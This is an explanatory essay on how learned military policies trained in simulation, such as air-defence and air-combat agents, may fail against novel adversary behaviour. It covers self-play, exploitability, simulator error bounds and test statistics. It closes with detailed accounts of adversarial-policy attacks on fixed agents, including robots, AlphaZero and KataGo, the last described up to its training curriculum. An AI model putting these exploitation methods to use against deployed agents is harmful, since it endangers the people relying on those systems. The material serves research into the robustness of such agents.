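# How learned military policies may behave when an adversary does something new

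## How a policy is trained and what lies outside its training

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. People can write such a rule by hand, such as "aim at the nearest drone", or a computer can learn one by practice, which makes it a learned policy. The practice usually takes place in a simulator, a program that imitates the part of the world where the system will work. Learned military policies include air-combat agents, decision aids that recommend courses of action, and general language models used in planning. Saab trained an air-combat agent in simulation and then flew it on a fighter, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Nellis Air Force Base describes an experiment in which decision aids produced options in under a minute. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape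 Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental US Army planning tool that uses a general language model.

Armed forces want these systems largely because they are fast. Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) describes an air-defence test in which software identified an incoming drone and a person ordered the launch of the interceptor. The company's chief executive said that the process could run without that person, and that a commander facing a jet-propelled drone sometimes has only a few seconds to decide.

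In a war, or in a crisis that could still end without one, an adversary may behave differently from the simulated attackers. The effect on a policy is easier to see after following one policy through its training.

### One air-defence policy

In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a policy to choose targets for four guns defending against fifty explosive drones. The simulated space is a box 200 metres square and 50 metres high. The guns protect three circular zones on the ground, with values of 2, 5 and 10, and stand in a row in front of them. The drones start in a narrow strip along the opposite edge and fly in straight segments, through random turning points, to random points of impact. They vary in speed, size and explosive charge.

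At each 0.1-second step, the policy receives an observation containing the estimated position and apparent charge of every drone, where each gun points, and whether it is ready to fire. The estimates contain errors. For example, a drone with a large charge registers as one with a small charge a tenth of the time. The policy then outputs an action, which assigns one target to each gun, and the simulator returns a reward. The reward is zero unless a drone strikes a zone, in which case it is minus the drone's charge multiplied by the zone's value. Palmas divides the reward by the most damage the attack could have done, so the score for a whole attack runs from −1 (everything got through) to 0.

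The policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. At first it chooses more or less at random. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then makes the actions that lead to reward more likely, and nobody specifies which drones matter. For each gun, the network gives every drone a probability, and the computer draws a target from those probabilities. A second output predicts how well the attack will go from that point on. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm compares what happened with this prediction, raises the probability of choices that did better than predicted, lowers the others, and limits how far any one batch can shift the policy. Thirty-two copies of the simulator ran side by side for 80 million steps, or about three months of simulated time.

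In 500 new attacks, the learned policy let through 40.7% of the possible damage, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule that ranked drones by their charge, their distance from the zones and the zones' value. This is a real gain, but the same random generator produced both the test attacks and the training attacks. Palmas also credits his policy with adapting, without retraining, to changes in the density and layout of an attack. His evaluation cannot support that claim, because its published settings keep the number of drones, the zones and the starting strip the same in every attack. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise compares a learned interceptor with classical guidance methods in the same curriculum (sequence of practice scenarios) used to train it.

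Palmas's drones follow paths that the computer sets before the attack begins, and they never react to the guns. The usual way to train against an opponent that does react is self-play, in which the policy plays against current or past copies of itself. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory did this for simulated dogfights. The software stores frozen earlier versions of the policy, and the newest version plays against them, meeting the stronger ones more often. Once it wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the store and training continues.

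A dogfight suits this method because both sides fly the same kind of aircraft. Guns and drones have different jobs, so the drones would need their own policy, with the opposite reward. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes three ways to train such a pair, in its case a wind-farm controller and an adversary that produces false sensor readings. The controller can train against only the latest adversary, against a pool of all earlier ones, or against an adversary that is learning at the same time.

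DeMay and colleagues write that self-play, with the right design and training, would give an agent broad knowledge of how to react to other agents it had not trained against. Much of the dispute over learned military policies is about how broad that knowledge would be.

### What the network does with something unfamiliar

The training distribution is the set of situations that occurred in a policy's training, together with how often each occurred. For Palmas's policy, it can be described almost completely. There were always fifty drones, all coming from one side. Two in five had a top speed of 10 metres a second, and one in ten had a large charge. A situation is out of distribution if it was absent from training or extremely rare in it. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in use.

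More training does not remove the problem. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) points out that an agent exploring by trial and error will not meet rare states often enough to guarantee how it will behave in them. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that even with infinite data and computing power, an agent would learn only to solve its training task.

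Yet the network will answer whatever numbers it receives. It multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer, and ends with a score f for each option. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(f(k)) / [exp(f(1)) + exp(f(2)) + … + exp(f(K))]

The probabilities always add up to 1 across the K options on the list. In Palmas's design, each gun's options are the fifty drones. The list does not include "none of these" or "ask the officer", so if the sensors reported a light aircraft as one of the fifty, it would receive a probability just as a drone would.

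A network can also give its top choice a very high probability on inputs far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) for networks built from ReLUs, common units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Palmas's network uses them too. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Far enough out in almost any direction, the input enters a region that extends without limit. From there the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to distance, so the softmax probability of the highest-scoring option approaches 1. The proof requires inputs that can grow without bound, but many real inputs are limited, including pixel values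 and Palmas's drone positions, which he scales to a fixed range. Hein and colleagues also found that extra training on noise images made their networks much less confident on inputs unlike the training data.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers contrary evidence from tests on eight datasets of images and text. The less the test data resembled the training data, the closer the networks' outputs came to one constant answer, which was roughly the best available to a network that had to ignore its input. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so the fixed constants in each layer dominate the result. They report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

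How much this should reassure a gun crew depends on what the constant answer is. Kang and colleagues gave some of their networks the option to abstain, which scored 0, against +1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, so the cautious choice was also the best one for a network with no useful information. Palmas's policy has no such option. If it ignored its input, it would choose targets without regard to where they are, and a baseline that chose randomly did worst of the three methods he compared.

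Both results concern networks that label or predict things, and a policy that controls something over time may behave differently. *XQCfD* (2026), which develops a method for improving robot policies that start from demonstrations, calls a network's behaviour outside its data "undefined" and builds a policy that falls back to giving all actions equal probability there. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, found that the spread of a policy's probabilities could be used to detect states it had never encountered, at least in their computer-generated test environments. In an unfamiliar state, a policy will therefore still produce an answer, which may be confident and wrong but need not be.

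### Three ways a crisis can depart from training

The simplest departure from training is a situation that the simulator could have produced but training left out, while the opponent behaves as usual. For example, one of the four guns might have broken down, or sea fog might have doubled the error in the drones' positions. Palmas's simulator has a setting for sensor error, but every training attack used the same value. An outside observer can't easily guess which changes will matter. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) reports on a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup on an otherwise empty table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts in a changed scene with no other red object, but in 4 of 50 with a second red object in view.

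An opponent may also behave in ways that the rules allow but that never appeared in training. Palmas's rules let each drone fly anywhere, so all fifty could converge on the most valuable zone. But the drones choose independently, and even if each picked one of the three zones with equal chance, all fifty would pick that zone only about once in 10^24 attacks. The 80 million steps of training therefore almost certainly contain no such attack, though a human planner might quickly think of it. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a study of simulated computer-network defence, reports a comparable effect. Every defending agent scored significantly lower against an unfamiliar attacker that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning. The study's tentative explanation is that this attacker preferred a route with fewer steps that the defenders could observe.

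A policy's training also leaves out actions and events that the simulator does not contain. Palmas, for example, leaves decoys and stealth drones to future work. In a crisis, the opposing state may telephone to say that its drones have lost their way and ask for time to recall them. The policy has no input for a telephone call and no action that means "wait".

*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) models novelty on "house rules", the local variations that people bring to a familiar board game, and notes that learned policies are often finely tuned to the original mechanics. *NovGrid* (2022) separates new or changed objects from changes in how the agent's own actions work. In air defence, a decoy would be a new object, and armour that made the guns' hits ineffective would change what firing does. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) observes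 that chess and Go have prescribed rules and no unexpected events like the burst pipes and broken-down cars of ordinary life. It says that probably no one knows how to build agents that would cope equally well if such events occurred.

The boundaries depend on the simulator. Once a developer adds decoys to the program, a decoy raid becomes a legal behaviour, which training may or may not include. *NovelGym* (2024) accordingly defines novelty relative to a particular agent, and adds that something can be new to an agent but irrelevant to it. For example, drones in a new colour would not affect Palmas's policy, which receives no information about colour.

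### Chance, exploitation and unintended novelty

Fog and a clever enemy can both take a policy outside its training, but the enemy may also search for the conditions in which the policy does worst. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a similar contrast between two devils. One is disorder, which may be hard to understand but does not change its ways once someone has understood it. The other is an opponent set on winning, who hides his policy and changes it when he sees that you are close to discovering it. Wiener wrote that a physicist can therefore live by his best moments, while a chess player is governed more by his worst. Sina Najafi, in an interview with the historian Peter Galison, traces Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, to his wartime work on an anti-aircraft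 predictor and the picture of the enemy pilot that went with it.

Suppose a policy fails completely against one attack pattern in every 100,000. If attacks come at random, the flaw adds at most a thousandth of a percentage point to average damage, and a test of 500 attacks has about a 0.5% chance of including the pattern. But an opponent who finds the pattern can use it every time. To find it, the opponent needs a stolen copy of the policy, a good imitation, or many chances to probe the real one. Such access is hard to get, though researchers who could practise against a strong Go program did train opponents that beat it.

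A rival can also do something new without meaning to exploit anything. It may field a new type of drone because the old factory closed. A local commander may misread an order. A government may hold its aircraft just short of the border to show restraint, in a pattern that no simulated attacker flew because none had a reason to show restraint. NovelGym's definition fits these cases because it depends on what the agent has met before, not on anyone's intentions.

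Unintended novelty is also the hardest of these to test for. Random draws from a simulator give a fair estimate of how a policy copes with chance, if the simulator's probabilities are accurate. Training an opponent to beat the policy gives some idea of the weaknesses a determined enemy could find. Neither method covers a confused or conciliatory rival, whose actions are neither random nor aimed at the policy's weak points. Such a rival may never expose the flaw an enemy would look for, but may still do something the simulator's author didn't think to include.

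## What theory guarantees about a policy trained against itself

A policy faces only its opponent's moves, whether they come from cunning or confusion. Game theory can sometimes offer a guarantee that holds against every possible opponent, so nobody has to predict those moves. Self-play is, in effect, an attempt to find a strategy with this guarantee. Whether a trained policy has it depends on how the training went and on whether the simulated game matches the one the two sides end up playing.

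### Equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A strategy can be a single move or a set of probabilities for choosing among moves. Let u(x, y) be the average amount the first player wins when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. The second player wins −u(x, y) on average.

Suppose the first player has settled on x and the second player knows it. The second player's best response is the y that makes u(x, y) as small as possible. The first player does best to pick the x whose worst case is least bad, which guarantees an average of

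v = max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)]

This number is the minimax value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the second player can hold the first to exactly this amount if both can choose their moves at random. *The Harder Path* (2026) restates the consequence that each player always has at least one minimax strategy. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) notes that longer games, in which one position leads to another, also have a single value. When both players use minimax strategies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own strategy.

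The exploitability of a strategy is how much more a best response wins against it than it could win against perfect play:

e(x) = v − [min over y of u(x, y)]

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) scores a pair of strategies, x and y, by averaging the two players' exploitabilities. The value v cancels out, leaving half the difference between what a best response to y would win against y and what x would win against a best response to x. The score is zero only when x and y form a Nash equilibrium.

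In rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of the game is 0. If a player chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, an opponent who always plays paper wins with probability 0.5 and loses with probability 0.2, gaining 0.3 a round on average. An opponent who always plays rock loses 0.1 a round on average, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.2. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.3. A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0.

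The minimum in these formulas covers every strategy the rules allow, including those nobody has tried. A policy with zero exploitability therefore averages at least v even against play that is entirely new to it, whether that play is a trap or a mistake. However, the policy may not take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mix only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock, although a player who noticed the habit could win every round with paper.

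### How idealised self-play reaches equilibrium

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the one before it. In rock-paper-scissors, this cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back. Every version loses every game to some opponent, so exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids the trap by computing a best response to the average of all earlier versions. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper. Paper is still the best response to an average of half rock and half paper, so the third version plays paper too. Paper and scissors then do equally well against the average. If every such tie goes to the newer move, the next three versions play scissors, the three after those play rock, and the tenth plays paper. The versions are still cycling, but their average is now 0.4 rock,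 0.3 paper and 0.3 scissors, with an exploitability of 0.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) reports the general result, which goes back to Julia Robinson, that the average strategies of fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

A short argument extends this to many other learning rules. A player's regret is the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play and what the player really earned. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies over many rounds, and let ū be the first player's average winnings. If neither player's regret exceeds ε a round, then

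max over x of u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε, and min over y of u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − ε

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a difference of at most 2ε. The exploitability of the average pair is half that difference, so it is at most ε. Any learning rule that drives average regret to zero therefore drives the exploitability of the average pair to zero.

These results apply to the average of all the versions, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) points out that classical theory establishes much less about the last one. Rudolph and colleagues explain that a player uses the average by drawing one stored version at random at the start of each game and playing it to the end. An air force that installed only the final network would lose the guarantee, even if the training software had kept every earlier copy as a practice partner, as the Johns Hopkins dogfighting software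 did. Some newer training methods aim to bring the final version to equilibrium.

### Time and unvisited states

Robinson's theorem describes what happens as the number of versions grows without limit. With neural networks, each new version in fictitious play requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem, so a training run can produce only a modest number of versions. Rudolph and colleagues trained seven algorithms for 10 million steps per run on five small games, such as versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. Preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling when the runs stopped.

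They chose these games partly because a computer can calculate exact exploitability for them in about 30 to 90 seconds. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this calculation is infeasible for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Researchers can instead train an opponent against the policy and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because an opponent that wins little may not have trained well enough to find the policy's weaknesses. The same limit applies to air combat and air defence, where positions and speeds vary continuously.

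Another difficulty is that as a policy improves through self-play, its training games rarely reach positions that two strong players would avoid, so it gets little correction there. An unexploitable policy must still respond well in those positions, because a weak or strange opponent might go there.

Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, measured a related problem, in which self-play never finds certain moves. They changed two simple card games so that the player had to walk across a grid to a particular square to choose each card or bet. The time limit allowed no wrong step, and a player who missed the square forfeited the game. The walking did not affect the strategy of the card game, so they could still calculate exploitability exactly. Without the walking, ordinary self-play did well.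 In Goofspiel, a bidding game, self-play's exploitability stayed at roughly 4 to 6 with ten-step walks. With twenty-step walks it stayed at about 6, which they describe as no meaningful learning, because the policy could not find its way to some squares.

Starting many of the practice games from the middle, at positions taken from 1,000 recorded games, solved most of the problem. The players in the recordings walked correctly but chose their cards at random, so the benefit came from the positions they reached rather than the quality of their play. Training that draws on past incidents can also mislead. In a game designed to show the danger, training that started only from recorded positions ended with an exploitability above 0.7, while ordinary self-play came close to zero. The recordings had misled the policy about how often the opponent would be in each hidden position. Mixing in games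 from the true start, with a label marking which kind each game was, greatly reduced the error.

A developer might skip the simulator and learn entirely from records of real encounters. Cui and Du proved that records of both sides playing at equilibrium are not enough. The records must also show what happens when either side departs from equilibrium, in any possible way, while the other keeps to it. Their proof compares two small games in which the first player picks a1 or a2 and the second picks b1 or b2. In both games, a1 earns the first player 0.25 against b1 and 0.5 against b2, while a2 earns 0.75 against b2. The games differ only in what a2 earns against b1, which is 0 in the first game and 1 in the second. Because of this difference, the equilibrium is a1 against b1 in the first game and a2 against b2 in the second.

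If the records contain no case of a2 against b1, no amount of other data can show which game is being played. Any method will then produce strategies whose exploitabilities add up to at least 0.25 in at least one of the two games. Military records probably have many such gaps, because they contain what past rivals did against the forces and doctrine of the time and seldom how a rival would respond to a policy that nobody has yet deployed.

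### Games that go round in circles

Simple self-play treats a policy's win over its latest version as progress over all versions. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that this assumes the game is transitive, meaning that if one player beats a second, it also beats everyone the second player beats. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, since rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet rock loses to paper. In a non-transitive game, a policy can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, and this can continue indefinitely. The paper proves that every game in which both sides have the same options is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other, so the practical question is how large the cyclic part is among strong players.

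*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that in the games people play for interest, cycles are common among middling strategies and rare near the top. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top. The middle can be extremely wide. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In that cycle, players use stones on their own half of the board to signal which strategy they are following, and then one of them loses on purpose according to a fixed table, which no one trying to win would do. On this account, strong players have fewer ways to surprise each other, so a large enough pool of practice opponents could cover them all.

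The experiments were consistent with the hypothesis. For most of the nine real games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different strengths, and they found the spinning-top shape. In simulated training, small pools of opponents led to endless cycling, while pools above a certain size nearly always led to the strongest strategy. But noughts and crosses alone has more than 10^567 strategies, so a sample of 1,000 could easily miss one that beats strong players and hardly anyone else. Wang and colleagues later found strategies like this in Go that beat a superhuman program but lost to human amateurs.

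Czarnecki and colleagues also report that the spinning-top shape is absent from Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing a limited force among several battlefields. In Blotto, the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing as play gets stronger. Assigning guns to drones, or aircraft to sectors, seems closer to Blotto than to a board game that has lasted because people enjoy getting better at it. If so, the reassuring part of the spinning-top argument, that stronger players need to mix fewer strategies, may not apply to much of what armed forces want policies to do.

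### A game with a missing move

Balduzzi and colleagues add that a strategy may look worthless because training has revealed only part of a cycle. If nobody ever played scissors, paper would always look better than rock. Rock becomes useful once scissors appears.

The same thing can happen when a simulator omits one of the rival's moves. Suppose each side chooses one move at the same time in a zero-sum game, and the table gives our side's payoffs. A and B might be two ways of opening fire, and Hold might mean holding fire. The rival's move 3 could be an approach that makes any shot a disaster, such as flying close to an airliner.

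| | Rival's move 1 | Rival's move 2 | Rival's move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Hold | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The simulator contains only moves 1 and 2. In that smaller game, playing A and B with equal probability earns 0 on average against either move, while Hold always loses half a point. Ideal self-play therefore converges to this mix and drops Hold. Within the simulator, the mix is an equilibrium with zero exploitability.

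Against a rival who plays move 3, this policy loses 3 every time. The best strategy for the full game plays Hold with some probability h and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Its average loss is 0.5h against move 1 or move 2, and 3(1 − h) against move 3. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, at h = 6/7, where the average loss is 3/7, or about 0.43, against every move. The trained policy's exploitability in the full game is therefore 3 − 3/7, or about 2.57.

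In the equilibrium of the full game, the rival plays move 3 only one time in seven. Yet the possibility of that move changes the best policy from never holding fire to holding fire most of the time. Tests in the simulator would favour the wrong policy, because the policy that usually holds fire loses 3/7 a round there, while the one that never does breaks even.

Adding the move to the simulator does not necessarily fix this. Suppose the simulated rival follows a script, playing move 3 in 5% of rounds and moves 1 and 2 equally often in the rest. A and B then lose 0.15 a round on average, and Hold loses 0.475, so training still drops Hold. Hold becomes worthwhile only when the rival plays move 3 in more than one round in seven. A simulated rival that was also training to win would soon reach that rate, because move 3 wins so much against a policy that never holds.

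### How much a small simulator error can cost

A simulator can also contain every move but get some of the probabilities wrong. The simulation lemma limits the harm from these errors. It applies to a real environment and a simulated one with the same states and actions. In each, the policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor just below 1. The value V of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, so it lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

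Let ε_R be the largest error in the rewards. Let ε_T be the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, found by adding up the differences over all possible next states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original lemma for one policy as

|V(real) − V(simulated)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / [2(1 − γ)²]

When γ is 0.99, V can be at most 100. If the rewards are exactly right and ε_T is 0.01, the lemma allows a policy's value in the simulator to differ from its real value by 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0002, or 49.5, even though only half a percent of the probability goes to the wrong next state at each step. The lemma allows a policy that is optimal in the simulator to fall short of the best real policy by twice as much, or 99 out of a possible 100, because the simulator may overvalue the chosen policy and undervalue the better one.

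The original lemma is too pessimistic, because it lets errors accumulate until more than the whole probability is wrong. Lobel and Parr replaced it with the tightest possible bound:

|V(real) − V(simulated)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / [1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)]

With the same numbers this gives 33, or 66 for a policy optimised in the simulator, which is still most of the range. The proof that the bound for a single policy can't be improved uses an example with two states, one of which earns 1 a step while the other earns nothing. The good state lasts for ever in one version of the world, but in the other each step carries a 1-in-200 chance of falling permanently into the bad state, which reduces the value from 100 to about 67. A stand-off would have this structure if it were stable in the simulator but could really turn at any moment into an irreversible war.

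These figures are upper bounds, and many simulators with an error of this size will cause much smaller losses. The (1 − γ)² in the original formula makes the bound grow with the square of the planning horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some researchers let a policy practise in a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

The lemma also assumes a known ε_T that bounds the simulator's error in every state and for every action. In a simulator with a scripted rival, the rival's behaviour is part of the transition probabilities, so any change in that behaviour is a simulator error. If, in some state, the rival does something that has zero probability in the simulator, the error there reaches its maximum of 2. The tight formula then permits a loss of 99 out of 100, so the lemma offers almost no protection.

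### Clean test records

Developers can also test a finished policy and count its failures. If a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 500 trials without a failure give a bound of about 0.6%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

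The rule requires the situations in use to come from the same distribution as the trials. If failure in the game with the missing move means losing 3 points, the trained policy will never fail in the simulator, so the upper bound on its failure rate shrinks towards zero as the tests continue. But a rival who plays move 3 makes it fail every time. Even if only 1% of the situations in use are of a kind that the tests left out, and the policy fails in all of them, the upper bound after 500 clean trials rises from 0.6% to about 1.6%. Nearly all of that extra risk is missing from the test record.

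Real crises would be the right trials, but there are too few of them. Ten without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate (using the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for so few trials). Even that bound assumes that crises are independent draws from an unchanging process, which they are not, because governments study earlier crises and change their behaviour.

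### When both sides can lose

The guarantees of equilibrium play apply to games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. A dogfight comes close to this, but a crisis usually does not, because both governments would rather avoid a war. Suppose each side can stand firm or give way. If only one stands firm, it receives 1 and the other receives −1. If both give way, each receives 0. If both stand firm, there is a war and each receives −10. The payoffs sum to zero in every case except war, but that one exception is enough that the guarantees no longer apply.

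This game has two equilibria in which one side stands firm and the other gives way, and a third in which each stands firm a tenth of the time. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the players can train separately without a problem. That isn't true here. Each government might train a policy in its own simulator and reach the equilibrium in which its own side stands firm. The two policies would then produce a war, even though each is an equilibrium strategy.

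Learning is also less reliable outside zero-sum games. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) states that fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge in these games in general, though it does in some classes, including games like this one where each side has two moves. In such a game, the equilibrium it reaches can depend on where it starts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that self-play in non-zero-sum games can oscillate and produce a policy that opponents can easily exploit.

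Outside zero-sum games, exploitability no longer measures the most damage a rival could do to a government. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best response is also the most damaging one, but in the crisis game, the best response to a side that stands firm is to give way. A policy that always stands firm would therefore look excellent in tests against rivals who pursue their own interests. It would do terribly against a rival who misread the situation, or whose own policy also stood firm. Always giving way is the only strategy guaranteed never to lose more than 1, but a rival who knew about it would stand firm every time.

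A designer might try to recover the guarantees by making the game zero-sum, scoring each side by its advantage over the other. Standing firm then scores 0 against a firm rival, because both sides lose the same amount in a war, and 2 against a rival that gives way. Giving way scores −2 against a firm rival and 0 against one that also gives way. A policy trained by self-play would quickly learn always to stand firm, and it would be unexploitable in the rescored game. If two governments each trained and deployed such a policy, they would go to war and lose 10 apiece under the original scoring.

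## Experiments that trained an opponent to beat a fixed policy

An adversarial policy is an opponent that uses only legal moves and learns to make one fixed policy, its victim, fail. Most earlier attacks on learned policies changed the victim's input, for example by altering the pixels of an image. An enemy often can't edit the data inside the other side's computers, but it can choose how to behave in front of that side's sensors.

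### Robots that won by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested whether an opponent could beat a fixed policy through its behaviour alone. Simulated robots with human-like bodies competed in a penalty shoot-out, a sumo match, and a contest in which a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. Four-legged robots also competed at sumo. Another team had trained the victim policies by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

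Freezing the victim turns the contest into an ordinary learning problem. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the adversary does a and the victim does b. If the victim's policy π never changes, the adversary faces the fixed probabilities

T′(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

Because the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is effectively part of the adversary's environment, and reinforcement learning can search for a best response to it. The adversary had no access to the victim's weights, but it could play any number of matches against the victim and observe what it did. The adversary's training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

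In the running contest, a normal blocker trained by self-play stopped the runner in 47% of matches. The adversary stopped it in 86% while lying on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner to the blocker by fixing its data on the blocker's joints at a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its matches against the adversary, but its losses against the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%.

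The adversary therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, even though it blocked poorly. An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner's network had presumably learned to rely on the blocker's posture, which is useful when the blocker stands up and blocks.

The attack worked less well in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than normal opponents did. It did poorly against four-legged victims. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the number of values in the victim's input that the adversary controls, which was 24 with human-like bodies and 15 with four-legged ones. But four-legged robots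 are also harder to topple, which could explain some of the difference. If Gleave and colleagues are right, Palmas's air-defence policy would be more vulnerable than either kind of wrestler, because an attacker with fifty drones controls 150 position coordinates.

### A best response to a copy of AlphaZero

The robots react at each instant without planning, and a policy that looks ahead might notice the trap. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, attacked programs that do look ahead, including a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search through possible continuations refines the choice. The copy examined 800 positions, called visits, before each move.

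The adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained also searches ahead. At the victim's turns in the search, it queries the victim's network and continues with a move the network suggests, so it plans against this particular player rather than a good one. They first tested the method in seven small games, against slightly flawed players whose exploitability can be computed exactly. It found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true value.

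Larger games show why the result is only a lower bound. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, the method won about 1.26 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets). An older technique with hand-written poker rules had won between 0.5 and 0.8 from the original Slumbot, but it won about 4 when its users restricted it to checking or calling until the third round of betting. The figure of 1.26 alone would have made Slumbot look much safer than it was.

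In Go, Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to estimate who is winning. The adversary won roughly 20% of its games against one version and 40% against the other. The version that lost 40% of those games won about three in four direct matches against the other version, so a developer who chose between them on that basis would have picked the more exploitable program.

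Both figures were far too low. When the adversary trained first against a victim with 1 search visit, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, who attacked a stronger Go program, interpreted the same results as 90% against a victim without search and 65% at 800 visits. Either way, the earlier attempts missed most of the weakness, because an adversary that starts against a full-strength opponent loses almost every game and learns little from the losses.

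The victim belonged to DeepMind and never played people, so its strength is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate that it was somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly better than the best player.

### How the attack on KataGo worked

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and its training took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one graphics processor. They estimated that it plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than about 128 search visits per move.

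The attacker had the same access to KataGo as anyone who can run a copy of the program. It could get the network's output for any board but could not read the weights. The version of KataGo under attack never changed.

The adversary started from random weights in a much smaller network than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It played against KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it. Two features helped it learn early on, when it lost every game. First, as in KataGo's own training, the network also predicted things such as who would own each point on the board at the end, so it could learn even from games it lost. Second, it trained on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents, which had 28 stages in the longer of the two training runs. It first played eleven versions of KataGo without search, in order of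 strength, moving on each time it won more than half its games. It then played the strongest version with more and more search, from 2 visits to 131,072, and had to win three-quarters of its games to advance.

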